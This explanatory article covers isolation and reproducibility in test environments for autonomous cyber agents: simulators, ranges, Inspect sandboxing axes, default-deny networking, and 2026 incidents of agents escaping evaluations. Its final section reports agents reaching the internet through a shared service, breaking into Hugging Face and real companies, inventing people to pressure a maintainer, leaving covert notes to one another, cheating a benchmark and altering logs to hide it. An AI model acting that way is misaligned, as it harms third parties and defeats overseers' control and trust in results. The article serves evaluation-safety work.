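# Isolated and reproducible test environments for autonomous cyber attack and defence agents

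## What these test environments are and why they exist

An autonomous cyber agent is a program that attacks or defends a computer network, choosing each step without human approval. Researchers develop and test these agents in closed environments. The simplest kind is a simulator, which models a network as states and rules without using real machines. An emulator runs real operating systems and software on virtual machines or in containers, which are isolated software packages that share one computer. A cyber range is a network of real or virtual machines for security tests and exercises. *Autonomous Cyber Operations Gym for Training and Evaluating AI Models for Defence* (Hürten, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) defines ranges as isolated, interactive platforms that copy civilian, company and critical-infrastructure networks.

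A test environment contains up to three kinds of program. An attacking (red) agent chooses and carries out steps to break into the test network. A defending (blue) agent watches the network and acts to prevent or undo intrusions. Simulated users (green agents) send mail, open files and log in to other machines, so that the network carries ordinary, harmless activity as well as an attack. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) ranks simulated users as equal in importance to the attacker, because without them a defending agent may learn to stop intrusions by methods that would also stop real users from working.

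The agents under test are of two kinds. Some are trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. Lohn, Knack and colleagues (2023) explain in *Autonomous Cyber Defence* that one program scores how well the agent has done, and another uses the scores to adjust the agent's behaviour. Many trials produce a policy, a rule for picking an action based on what the agent observes. A defending agent trained this way is a learned defender. The others are language-model agents, in which a large language model chooses each step and issues commands through tools such as a terminal. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) give their attacking agent an entry point and a set of objectives, but no script for the attack.

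The two families of agents need different environments. A reinforcement learner usually starts with no knowledge of networks and chooses from a fixed list of actions, so it needs an enormous number of runs that each take little compute, which a simulator can supply. A language model already has knowledge from its training text and types commands meant for real software, so its environment has to run real software.

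### One episode from reset to score

An episode is one run of a scenario from its starting state to its end. For example, in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) tested defending agents on 37 virtual machines in Crate, a cyber range that the Swedish Defence Research Agency runs. The network imitates an organisation that tracks maintenance, buys spare parts and stores salary records.

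At the start of the run, Crate restores every machine from a snapshot, a saved copy of its complete state, and the experimenters let the system settle for half an hour. A random draw has already decided whether simulated users will be present, which of two attack strategies the attacker will follow, and which of three minor machines will be missing. The attacking agent, an automated tool named Lore, then starts from a machine that the defending agent can neither monitor nor control, so the defender can contain the intrusion but not end it.

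Every 30 seconds, the experiment's software fetches new events from the network's monitoring system. Fixed rules translate some of them into attack steps, such as an attempt to use a vulnerability on the file server, and add these to a database that also holds the inventory of machines and the alerts so far. The defending agent observes only this database. If the database has changed, the agent returns a single action: wait, power off a machine, or block traffic between a machine and the other parts of the network. The software turns that action into a command and sends it.

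The defender also receives a penalty at each step, based on ratings from 1 to 5 that an outside party gave the machines for confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each machine on which the attacker holds high-level access adds its confidentiality and integrity ratings to the penalty. Each machine the defender has switched off adds its availability rating, and each machine it has cut off adds half that rating. The file server, for example, has an availability rating of 4, so powering it down adds 4 at that step and at each later one. Which machines the attacker holds is determined from Lore's own log, not the alerts. The run ends after two hours, or at most 240 decisions, and the score is the negative of the total penalty.

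The best learned defender performed poorly in 134 such episodes. With simulated users present and an attacker that explored widely, it averaged −8,597, against −10,875 for a dummy agent that did nothing. When the attacker went straight for the payroll machine, the dummy did better, averaging −2,883 against the learned defender's −5,812. Much of the poor performance was due to the simulated users, whose harmless activity set off false alerts. Without them, the same defender had scored −3,214 against the same attacker. Five people with experience in log analysis, a very small comparison group, averaged about −2,900 against both attackers.

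A language-model agent follows a similar loop. It observes mostly the output of its last command, and its action is the next command. Scoring is usually simpler. On MHBench, an open-source platform of multi-machine test networks, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues stopped each run after 60 minutes and counted flags, which are hidden pieces of text that an intruder can read only after breaking into the right machine. On commercial ranges without flags, they counted the machines the attacker had gained full control of.

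### The formal frame

Reinforcement-learning researchers model this kind of task as a partially observable Markov decision process. Hicks and colleagues define it with seven parts, which correspond to the Swedish experiment as follows.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the 37-machine network |
|---|---|---|
| S | the possible states | the full condition of all machines, including what the attacker holds |
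| A | the possible actions | wait, power off a machine, cut a machine off |
| P | the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action | whatever the attacker, the users and the software do next |
| R | the possible rewards | the cost of a step, with a minus sign |
| Ω | the possible observations | the contents of the alert database |
| O | the probability of each observation, given the state and the action | how reliably the monitoring reports what has happened |
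| γ | the discount factor, between 0 and 1 | 1: later costs count in full |

The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return. From time t onwards the return is

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

where each r is the reward at one step. The discount factor fixes how far ahead the agent has reason to care. With γ = 0.99, a penalty that arrives a hundred steps after the next one still carries about 37 per cent of its weight. With γ = 0.9 it carries almost none, and a defender trained that way has little reason to prevent an intrusion that takes hours to do its damage.

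"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. "Partially observable" means that the agent never sees the state directly. A defender sees alerts, some of them false, and many intrusions raise none. Nyberg and colleagues reduce the problem by keeping past alerts in the database, so that the present observation includes some of the history.

P includes the attacker and the users, because to the defender they are part of the environment, just as the machines are. Replacing one attacker with another therefore changes the problem the defender was trained to solve. The designer also chooses the rewards, and the mathematics can't establish whether the chosen values are right. Hicks and colleagues give a typical set: −2 when a machine is compromised, −1 for restoring one, and +0.1 for leaving things alone.

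### Why a live network will not do

An attacking agent that succeeds against a real system damages it, and may reach machines whose owners never agreed to a test. Incidents in 2026 showed that this can happen even when the agent runs inside a test environment.

Defending agents are also dangerous. One of the learned defenders in the Swedish experiment, trained without false alerts, shut down and disconnected so much of the network that it scored −13,205 against the attacker heading for the payroll machine, more than four times the penalty for letting the attack run. On a working company network, it would have done more harm than the attacker.

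A reinforcement learner also has to make many such mistakes to improve. Oesch, Austria and colleagues (2024) estimate in *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* that an agent needs thousands of rounds, possibly millions, each starting from a known state and ending in a reset. They rule out a real network on time alone, since someone would have to reconfigure it after every round. Nyberg and colleagues trained their agents for 2 million steps in a simulator. At one step every 30 seconds, the same training on real machines would take almost two years of uninterrupted attack.

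Comparing two defenders also requires testing both against the same attack from the same starting point, several times. Real intruders do not repeat their attacks on request, and they leave no reliable log of what they achieved. Language-model agents can skip the training rounds, but they need these repeated tests just as much.

Developers test agents on live networks at the end of the process. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite ARTEMIS, a group of language-model agents that probed an 8,000-machine university network and outperformed nine of ten human testers. Oesch and colleagues describe CASTLE, a programme run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, in which developers must finally demonstrate their defending agents on a section of an existing network. Such trials can show that an agent works outside the laboratory, but live networks are a poor place to build one.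 When Oesch and colleagues wrote in 2024, nobody was yet using autonomous defending agents in practice.

### Isolation and reproducibility

A test environment that stands in for a live network must be isolated and reproducible. Isolation means that nothing an agent does inside the environment affects anything outside it, and that nothing enters unless the experimenter allows it. Reproducibility means that the experimenter can restore the same starting conditions and run the test again. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) names reproducibility explicitly, stating that autonomous defence depends on "controlled and reproducible environments".

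Isolation makes testing safer and helps keep the results valid. An agent with internet access may find a published solution to the exercise and copy it, and its score then measures its ability to search. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues list retrieving such solutions among the behaviours that emerged in their experiments. Hürten and colleagues also isolate emulated networks from each other, so that several can run at once without interfering.

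Reproducibility makes agents' scores easier to compare. If two defenders start from the same snapshot, a difference in their scores has fewer possible explanations. Reproducibility also helps with safety work, because an experimenter who can restore the conditions under which an agent misbehaved can look for the cause, change something, and check whether the fault returns. Resetting the environment also removes whatever the last attacker left behind.

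Restoring the same starting conditions does not reproduce the same outcome, because the attacker, users and timing vary from run to run. The Swedish group therefore ran about 30 episodes for each type of agent. Isolation and reproducibility can also conflict. Nyberg and colleagues concede that their study will be hard for outsiders to replicate, since they cannot share the network or the attack tool publicly. They released the logs instead.

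### From the Cyber Grand Challenge to cyber ranges

Both requirements shaped the first large contest between such machines, DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge. Seven automated systems competed in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. Each had to find flaws in programs it had never analysed, repair its own copies, and prove that its rivals' copies were still vulnerable. DARPA's rules (2014) allowed no human help.

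According to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge* page, the contest ran on a "purpose-built, air-gapped network", one with no connection to any other. As a second barrier, the programs ran only on DECREE, an extension of the Linux operating system that DARPA had made incompatible with all other software, so an attack that worked in the contest had no targets elsewhere. DECREE also helped make runs repeatable. LegitBS's *What is DECREE?* (2016), written by the organisers of the human hacking contest at the DEF CON conference, states that a DECREE program given the same starting conditions and inputs should produce the same outputs through the same sequence of instructions. In exchange, the contest was less realistic, since these programs could not even open a file.

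The scoring method of 2014 multiplied three quantities for each program in each round:

score = availability × security × evaluation

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and fell when a repair slowed the program down or broke its functions. Security was 2 if no rival proved a flaw and 1 if any did. Evaluation rose from 1 to 2 with the share of rivals whose copies the system had broken. A system that beat three of its six rivals, kept its own copy safe and lost no function would score 1 × 2 × 1.5 = 3. One that stopped every attack by wrecking the program would score 0, and the Swedish cost formula also discourages similar tactics.

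DARPA (2016) confirmed Mayhem, from the Pittsburgh team ForAllSecure, as the winner and invited it to play against people at DEF CON. The final lasted nearly twelve hours according to DARPA's page, but the start and end times in Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge* archive give a little over nine hours, for 96 rounds. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge* collection still offers the programs, submissions, scores and tools for anyone to reuse.

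Lohn and colleagues point out that machine learning was almost absent from that contest, although reinforcement learning had great success at Go in the same year. Cybersecurity lacked a place for learning agents to practise. Other fields had "gyms", simulations with a standard format that let any learning agent send actions and receive observations and rewards. In 2020, one of the most advanced public tools of this kind for cybersecurity was an undergraduate's thesis project. Several more appeared within about two years, many of them from defence and intelligence bodies: CybORG from Australia, which became the basis of the CAGE competitions, FARLAND from MITRE and the US National Security Agency, CyberBattleSim from Microsoft, CyGIL from Canada and Yawning Titan from Britain.

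Language models needed a different kind of test, so researchers borrowed capture-the-flag tasks from human contests. The agent must break into something and retrieve a piece of text called the flag, which a program can compare with the correct answer. Collections such as Cybench and NYU CTF Bench turned these tasks into benchmarks. The strongest models now solve so many of them that researchers have moved on to testing agents on whole networks.

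Those networks are often older than the agents. Crate has hosted security exercises for people since 2008. But researchers have only recently begun testing learned defenders on real machines, and the networks have been small. Every earlier study of this kind that Nyberg and colleagues found used a network of fewer than ten computers.

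## How an agent is sealed off from the outside

The Cyber Grand Challenge could run behind an air gap because everything the competing systems needed was on site. A language-model agent can rarely run this way, because the model is usually on its provider's computers and the evaluator reaches it over the internet. Evaluators therefore leave the model outside and run its commands in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that should give them no access to anything else.

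Inspect, an open-source framework for testing AI models, works this way. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, released it in May 2024 and added a set of sandboxing tools in August 2025. Other evaluators, including METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, have adopted both.

### The model outside, its commands inside

Nothing inside the sandbox needs to contact the model, because Inspect runs outside the sandbox and passes commands and output between them. To list the files in a directory, for example, the model produces text requesting the command. Inspect reads the request, runs the command inside the sandbox, and returns the output to the model as text.

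UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* gives security as the first reason for this design, because every command has to go through Inspect. The evaluator can also switch to a stronger sandbox without changing the rest of the agent. UK AISI's *Sandboxing* documentation lists eight options, from no sandbox to full virtual machines.

The split gives only partial protection because a tool's own code runs outside the sandbox, in the same process as the evaluation. Only the work that the tool hands over runs inside. A web-search tool therefore still works when the sandbox has no network connection. Docker, which makes the most familiar container software, similarly warns that, in its own sandboxes, some helper programs that a model can call run on the host, the computer underneath the sandbox, and that users should treat them as trusted parts of the host. An evaluator therefore has to check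 each tool as well as the sandbox. UK AISI also expects that agents may one day attack Inspect's own code from inside the sandbox, and is considering defences.

### Tooling, host and network

UK AISI's sandboxing protocol, published with the toolkit, classifies isolation along three axes.

The tooling axis describes which tools the model has and whether it can execute code. Under the tightest restrictions, the model might have only a function that lists files. Under the loosest, it has a command line and can run any program in the sandbox or write new ones.

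The host axis concerns the computer that runs the test environment. A tight setting prevents the agent from escaping to that computer or damaging it. Inspect's "local" option is the loosest possible setting because it runs commands directly on the evaluator's machine.

The network axis controls the sandbox's contact with other systems, including the internet. The tightest setting gives the sandbox no network. Progressively looser settings let it reach a few other machines in the same test, a short list of outside addresses, or everything.

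An evaluator can set the tooling, host and network axes separately. An agent that answers questions from web pages may need the internet but no command line. A cyber agent usually needs a command line, since it can't attack anything without running commands, but no internet. Because its tools are less restricted, containment depends mostly on the host and network settings.

An agent's isolation should be as strict as the risk requires, a principle that UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* (2026) describes as "matching containment to the risk of the work". At the Institute, a senior person responsible for the evaluation and a technical lead decide how strict the isolation should be. In 2025 the Institute was mainly concerned that agents would accidentally damage infrastructure. But it was also running more evaluations that test whether an agent can escape, and these need a stronger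 sandbox than ordinary tasks.

### Containers, clusters and virtual machines

*SideKernel* (2026), which presents a sandbox for coding agents, sorts sandboxes by where the security boundary lies. Containers and virtual machines differ in how they use the kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls memory, files and devices for every other program. Containers on one computer share its kernel, while a virtual machine has its own.

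| | Shares with the host | Cost | UK AISI's stated use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containers (Docker Compose) | The kernel | Low: fast to start, many per server | Getting started with agent evaluations that need several containers |
| Cluster of containers (Kubernetes) | The kernel of whichever computer each container lands on, unless the operator adds a barrier | Low per container, but someone has to run the cluster | More complex environments, with containers starting and stopping on demand |
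| Virtual machines (Proxmox) | The physical hardware, through a layer of software that divides it up | Higher: each machine carries a whole operating system | High-risk evaluations |

Containers are popular because they use little memory and start quickly. *UI-CUBE* (2025), a test of agents that operate desktop software, fits about 15 of them on a server with 16 GB of memory, and each is ready in under 20 seconds. The paper considers containers sufficient because its tasks involve applications and not the operating system. That reasoning applies less well to cyber agents, whose task is often to take control of an operating system. *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out that a flaw in a shared kernel affects every container that uses it. UK AISI advises evaluators not to rely on a restricted user account inside a container to hold an adversarial model, and leaves them responsible for keeping the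 host's software up to date.

A cluster can run more containers, but it does not necessarily isolate them better. On Hawk, METR's platform for running Inspect evaluations in the cloud, many containers have no kernel boundary by default, according to METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation*. gVisor, a substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program, can add this boundary. It intercepts and handles a container's requests so that the container never touches the host's kernel directly, according to Kubernetes documentation, but this slows programs down. The Kubernetes project also publishes a policy that rejects any sandbox that lacks gVisor or shares the host's network.

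Using virtual machines as sandboxes now adds less overhead than it once did. *Tracekit Box* reports that Firecracker, which runs very small virtual machines with only a few simulated devices, starts one in a few hundred milliseconds. Kata Containers puts each container in its own small virtual machine. Speed is therefore a weaker reason to choose plain containers than it used to be, although memory use still matters when a scenario needs dozens of machines.

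How well a virtual machine isolates an agent also depends on the machine's connections to the host. In *Airlock*, Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) add a checkpoint that enforces rules on all of an agent's network and storage traffic, even if the agent has taken over its whole machine. File operations and short network messages slowed by less than 15 per cent, but network bandwidth fell by half or more. They report little effect on typical agent tasks. A test that moves large amounts of data between machines would be affected more.

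The Inspect framework blocks any shared folder that would let a Docker sandbox write to the host, because an agent could use that access to change the settings for later runs. Evaluators can instead share a folder as read-only or copy the files in at the start.

### Closed unless a rule opens it

Default-deny networking blocks all traffic unless a rule permits it. The Docker configuration that Inspect generates gives the sandbox no network access. But if an evaluator supplies a custom configuration, it completely replaces the generated one. Docker allows outbound internet access by default, so the evaluator has to add the restriction to the custom configuration.

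Most cyber tasks need something in between, since an attacking agent has to reach its targets. An internal network connects the machines of one test to each other and to nothing else. By default, a Hawk sandbox can reach only the other containers in its own run and a service that looks up their names. Hawk also blocks the addresses from which cloud machines obtain their credentials. METR requires default-deny for cyber evaluations, meaning the agent must not reach the internet or the surrounding infrastructure unless the evaluation explicitly includes them.

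If a task needs the internet, the evaluator can list the permitted hosts. At Hawk's strict level, this list overrides whatever the task's own files specify. Many deployments then route the traffic through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each request against the list and records it. By default, the proxy allows requests that fetch data and blocks most that send it. For example, an agent can copy a public code repository from GitHub but can't upload changes to it. METR acknowledges that these measures don't fully prevent data from reaching a permitted host.

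The proxy also helps keep credentials out of the sandbox. Hawk holds the model credentials in the trusted process that runs the evaluation, and rejects any configuration that contains a model provider's key. If the agent needs to log in to another service, the proxy can add the password or access token after the request leaves the sandbox. *Tracekit Box* gives the agent a placeholder, which its proxy replaces with the real value only for named hosts. The proxy also removes that value from the replies. An agent can still use whatever access the credential grants, so the credential should permit as little as possible. For example, METR specifies a read-only token for copying a private repository.

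### Keeping simultaneous runs apart

Evaluators often run the same task many times at once. If one agent could read another's files, it might find the answer there, and the runs would no longer be independent tests. Inspect gives each run its own sandbox, even when the runs share one sandbox definition. Hawk adds network rules that tie each sandbox to its own run. METR stresses that these rules are what separate the sandboxes, because the part of the cluster that holds them all is not itself a boundary.

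*AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of risky behaviour by office agents, extends the separation to the agent's memory. Each run gets a fresh container, workspace and session. Before deleting them, the evaluation software exports the agent's work and records of its actions. If the researchers keep a container to investigate a fault, they exclude it from later runs.

Runs also compete for the same hardware. If one task uses up the server's memory, another agent's commands could fail, which would make that agent look less skilled than it is. Inspect lets evaluators cap each container's memory and processor use, and by default it runs no more than two Docker sandboxes per processor at a time. Some sharing is harder to remove, such as Hawk's use of a single public address for all outbound traffic, which means that a website that blocks one agent may block all of them.

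### What the seal costs in realism

A sandbox with no outside access is often a poor test. Human intruders download tools, read documentation and look up error messages, and an agent that can't do the same may fail for reasons unrelated to its ability. UK AISI built its toolkit partly because existing sandboxes could run Python code safely but might block the agent's access to the internet or the file system. It also found it hard to predict which tools a model would need.

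The safest remedy is to install all software in advance. Inspect can run from ready-made images, which are stored copies of a container's software, on a machine with no internet connection. The agent then has only the software the evaluator thought to include. Allowing access to a public package index, a site from which programmers download software, removes that limit but creates a route to the outside. Portland State University's *Setting up a proxmox host*, a guide to a teaching laboratory, describes two networks. One gives the virtual machines internet access for updates, and the other carries the attack traffic and has no outside connection. This works for students who follow instructions, but an evaluator testing an autonomous agent would want to disconnect the update network before the run starts.

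Another approach is to imitate outside services. *AgentS4D* routes the web, mail and messaging services in its tasks through controlled versions that record every request. Its containers still have outbound internet access, and the agent is just not told to use it. That may be acceptable for office work, but it is weak isolation for an agent meant to attack systems.

The protections can also distort the network the agent is attacking. Some of Hawk's most isolated sandboxes have no network card, and a relay carries the connections between machines. The relay accepts a connection even where no service is listening, then drops it. An agent that scans the network for running services, an early step in many intrusions, would get misleading results. METR tells evaluators to run such tasks in a different kind of sandbox, which isolates the agent less strictly but keeps the test valid.

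Even a sealed environment can reveal who built it. In an experiment with an agent called OpenClaw, UK AISI at first blocked all external access except through its own proxies to language models, but names in the network settings and security certificates still referred to the Institute. An agent that can tell it is being tested may behave differently.

Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) propose in *AI Sandboxes* that a claim about how a system will behave in use can be no stronger than the weakest evidence it depends on. For example, an agent's failure in a sandbox without internet access is poor evidence that it would fail with access. The evaluator can report only that the agent failed without access, or can loosen the isolation and accept more risk. Sandbox escapes in 2026 made the second choice harder to justify.

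### One evaluation, axis by axis

In a hypothetical test, a language-model agent tries to break into a small company's network. The targets are a mail server, a file server and an office computer, and the flag is on the file server. The agent works from a fourth machine, and the evaluator wants ten runs.

The agent gets a command line and Python. It doesn't get web search, which would run outside the sandbox and might turn up a published solution.

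The agent's goal is to take control of machines, and the evaluator doesn't know how capable it is, so the work counts as high-risk on the host axis. The evaluator therefore chooses virtual machines on Proxmox, with no folders shared with the host. Ten simultaneous runs of four machines each require 40 virtual machines and, at 2 GB per machine, 80 GB of memory. A smaller server would have to take the runs in batches. Containers might be enough for a simple exercise with a model already known to be weak at hacking.

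Each run's four machines share an internal network with no outside connection. The evaluator installs common security tools on the agent's machine beforehand. The model's credentials and the correct flag stay with Inspect, which checks the agent's answer against the flag.

For sensitive runs, METR recommends that the evaluator inspect the network rules actually in force before starting, because Hawk doesn't yet test its isolation automatically. Network rules limit which systems an agent can reach but not what it does on them, so a person can also approve or reject the agent's commands during the run.

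If the agent gets stuck in the first trial because it lacks a software package, the evaluator can add the package to the agent's machine and restart all ten runs with the network still closed. The evaluator could instead allow access to the package index through a proxy, but that isn't necessary here.

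## What the isolation failures of 2026 showed

Between 21 July and 4 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute each disclosed that agents under test had acted against real people or organisations. All three had removed the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work, to measure the most the models could do. That left the test environment as the main barrier between the agents and everyone else. The Institute had left this barrier open on purpose, Anthropic had left it open by mistake, and OpenAI had closed it but the agents found a way through.

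### Open by design

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models attacked two cyber ranges. The Institute gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the exercise. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

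In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented several people to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledges that several cases came close and that avoiding harm in them depended on human vigilance.

No agent tried to break out of its virtual machine or attack the Institute's own systems. Isolation was tight on the host axis of the Institute's protocol, but the network axis was at its loosest setting. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, calls the outcome "entirely unsurprising" for agents with open internet access and no filters. The Institute had accepted that risk with earlier, weaker models, and admits that it didn't revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved.

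### Open by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 runs in which Claude could have had internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. All six involved test environments from Irregular, a company that assesses AI models' cyber skills for their developers. The two companies had misunderstood each other, so the machines had internet access even though Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that they had none.

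Four of the six runs attacked the same company, which had the same name as the fictional target. The agents obtained credentials there and gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another run, harmful code that Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 outside systems. Neither of the first two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed anything.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in transcripts that the first search had missed, which brought the total to seven runs. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, many of them from outside cybersecurity, and found no other case as serious. OpenAI (2026) also reported that one of its models had broken into a real website from Irregular's environment after receiving the same false assurance about the internet.

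Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* puts the frequency at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. That rate isn't comparable to the Institute's 10 in 122, because every run at the Institute had an open connection. Irregular counted all its advanced simulations, and Anthropic counted every run in which Claude might have had a connection, so neither company's figure measures how likely an agent with open access is to misuse it.

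### Closed, with one shared service

OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent must turn a software flaw into a working attack and retrieve a flag. According to OpenAI (2026), the sandboxes could reach only an internal service that supplied software packages, a compromise evaluators often choose over a direct connection. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the service, used it to reach the internet, and then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

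OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never planned to release, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data, including four code repositories. They also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

The shared service also connected agents that were supposed to work alone. Every sandbox could reach it, so agents used it to leave notes for one another. About 1,200 agents used this channel between 7 and 13 July, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). The figure comes from an inquiry by the AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research.

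OpenAI had several chances to intervene sooner. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the notes and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. Staff traced a monitoring alert from 27 June to an ExploitGym run, but according to OpenAI's technical report, the people on call saw no need to stop the run. The agents' activity brought the service down on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. The company didn't connect its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

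### Tasks with no way to finish

Many of the agents that left their assigned networks were stuck on their tasks. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These 198 made up 22 per cent of the benchmark but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes. Agents were more than 40 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as one that an OpenAI model had solved.

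The figures don't prove that the 198 tasks are impossible, although ExploitGym's creators think some may be. They also don't separate the effect of a task's difficulty from the effect of the time spent on it. Agents rarely gave up on tasks they couldn't solve, so they worked on them for longer, and OpenAI found that agents with a larger reasoning allowance were more likely to take part in the exchange of notes.

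OpenAI traces part of this behaviour to training. On 12 May, an agent whose training task depended on a file it couldn't reach left a note asking other agents for it, the first of its kind. When agents in training got around such obstacles by tampering with their surroundings, they sometimes earned a reward, which made them more likely to do it again.

At the Institute, errors in some prompts led agents to believe that the exercise had no solution within its limits. But other agents went outside those limits even though they had all the instructions needed to solve it as intended. At Anthropic, agents in two of the first three incidents turned to the internet after failing to reach their simulated target. The model in the January incident broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

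Models respond differently to an impossible task. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside the stated limits, and counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82 per cent of runs, the later Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent, and Sonnet 5 in 12 per cent. Another program was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so an ordinary test would probably produce lower rates. Anthropic is also wary of using these results to rank its models precisely. But all the models faced the same kind of impossible task, so such a wide gap suggests that much of the behaviour comes from the model.

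### How a leak spoils the measurement

ExploitGym is meant to measure whether an agent can exploit a particular flaw. OpenAI's agents spent much of their effort finding the answers instead. They broke into Hugging Face because they inferred that it might store ExploitGym's solutions. According to Greenblatt, within four hours they had a cheat that worked on the whole benchmark.

Most of the agents involved already had the correct flag but kept going. They had read that the published version of ExploitGym also checks whether the agent used the intended flaw, and they wanted evidence to satisfy this check. OpenAI's own version had no such check, so the continued attack on Hugging Face could not improve their scores, and a flag obtained by cheating would have counted as a success. A score from such a run would overstate the model's hacking skill, and nobody could detect this from the score alone.

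The leaks also meant that runs were no longer independent trials. If 1,200 agents pool their discoveries, one agent's success may depend on the work of many others, and an average over their runs doesn't measure what a single agent can do alone. The Institute had this problem on a smaller scale when one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol also reused a credential that another developer's model had left in public, so its run depended partly on that model's earlier work.

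Some of OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating from the automatic grader by erasing or altering the records of what they had done. These attempts did not affect the logs that the graders and monitors used, but they might have worked if an evaluator had kept the only log inside the sandbox.

In Irregular's environment, an agent's attack on the real company did not show whether the agent could have beaten the simulated one. Irregular says that the real website lacked several common protections and that most frontier models could easily exploit it. Counting an attack on the real company as a success would have overstated what the exercise showed about the agents' capabilities.

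### Operational failure or alignment failure

On 30 July, Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model through a test, and an alignment failure is one in which the model acts against its developers' intentions. Anthropic reasoned that Claude had been wrongly told it had no internet access, so it arguably had good reason to treat the real systems it found as part of the exercise.

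A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still blamed the company's operational security but also named two alignment faults: motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

Anthropic later explained why it had changed its mind. In July it had relied on Claude's written reasoning, in which Mythos 5 repeatedly called the internet a simulation. It then showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each output from the incident separately. They judged 79 per cent of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion at only about 1 per cent of its steps.

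The researchers also replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, with edits that made it more obvious that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that its target might be real in about 88 per cent of these replays, up from about 11 per cent, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45 per cent. Only an unambiguous statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet stopped it following its original route.

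These replays are the strongest evidence against the July judgement. If a mistaken belief had caused the behaviour, weakening the belief should have reduced it. The evidence is limited because replays can't reproduce the original environment perfectly, and what a model writes about its beliefs may not match what drives its actions.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. It attacked significantly less often in replays that hinted the company was out of scope. Anthropic's internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, but it continued in most replays, so stopping may have been luck.

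Irregular doesn't think the incident reveals anything particularly notable about any model's capabilities or behaviour, because most frontier models could have broken into such a poorly protected site. This is a fair point about capability, but it doesn't explain why an agent would continue after recognising that the site belonged to a real company.

After investigating, OpenAI accepted that its models had behaved badly, but it also found that their behaviour depended on the set-up. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the public ChatGPT product's instructions and software.

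Operational mistakes, such as poor quality control in training, can also cause alignment failures that make a model more dangerous to test. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In a simplified simulation of the OpenAI incident, this version attacked a simulated Hugging Face in 38 per cent of runs, while none of the eight ordinary Claude models tested did.

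Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. That is a good reason to fix isolation first, but it doesn't excuse the models' behaviour. METR has agreed to investigate the four incidents independently.

### What evaluators changed

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models. Before resuming them, it asked every organisation that tests these models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of practices. The Institute and OpenAI have announced changes that overlap with those practices.

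Anthropic now expects evaluators to close the network by default, permit only the connection to the model, and test the isolation before every evaluation. A simple connection test would have exposed the fault in Irregular's environment. Irregular also wants to recheck fictional names before each run, because someone may register a matching web address after the designers have finished the scenario. At the Institute, a connection test would have found only the open connection the evaluators intended. The Institute will therefore require staff to justify internet access in each case, and is building finer network controls into its ranges.

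OpenAI's leak would have been harder to catch, because the company had tested its sandbox and an ordinary check of the settings would not have revealed unknown flaws in the package service. Anthropic asks evaluators to go further and have the model under test try to escape before the evaluation starts, under close supervision and without internet access. This might have exposed the flaws at OpenAI, since its own models eventually found them. OpenAI is developing automatic tests of this kind. It is also adding a second, independent layer of network controls, and isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes share.

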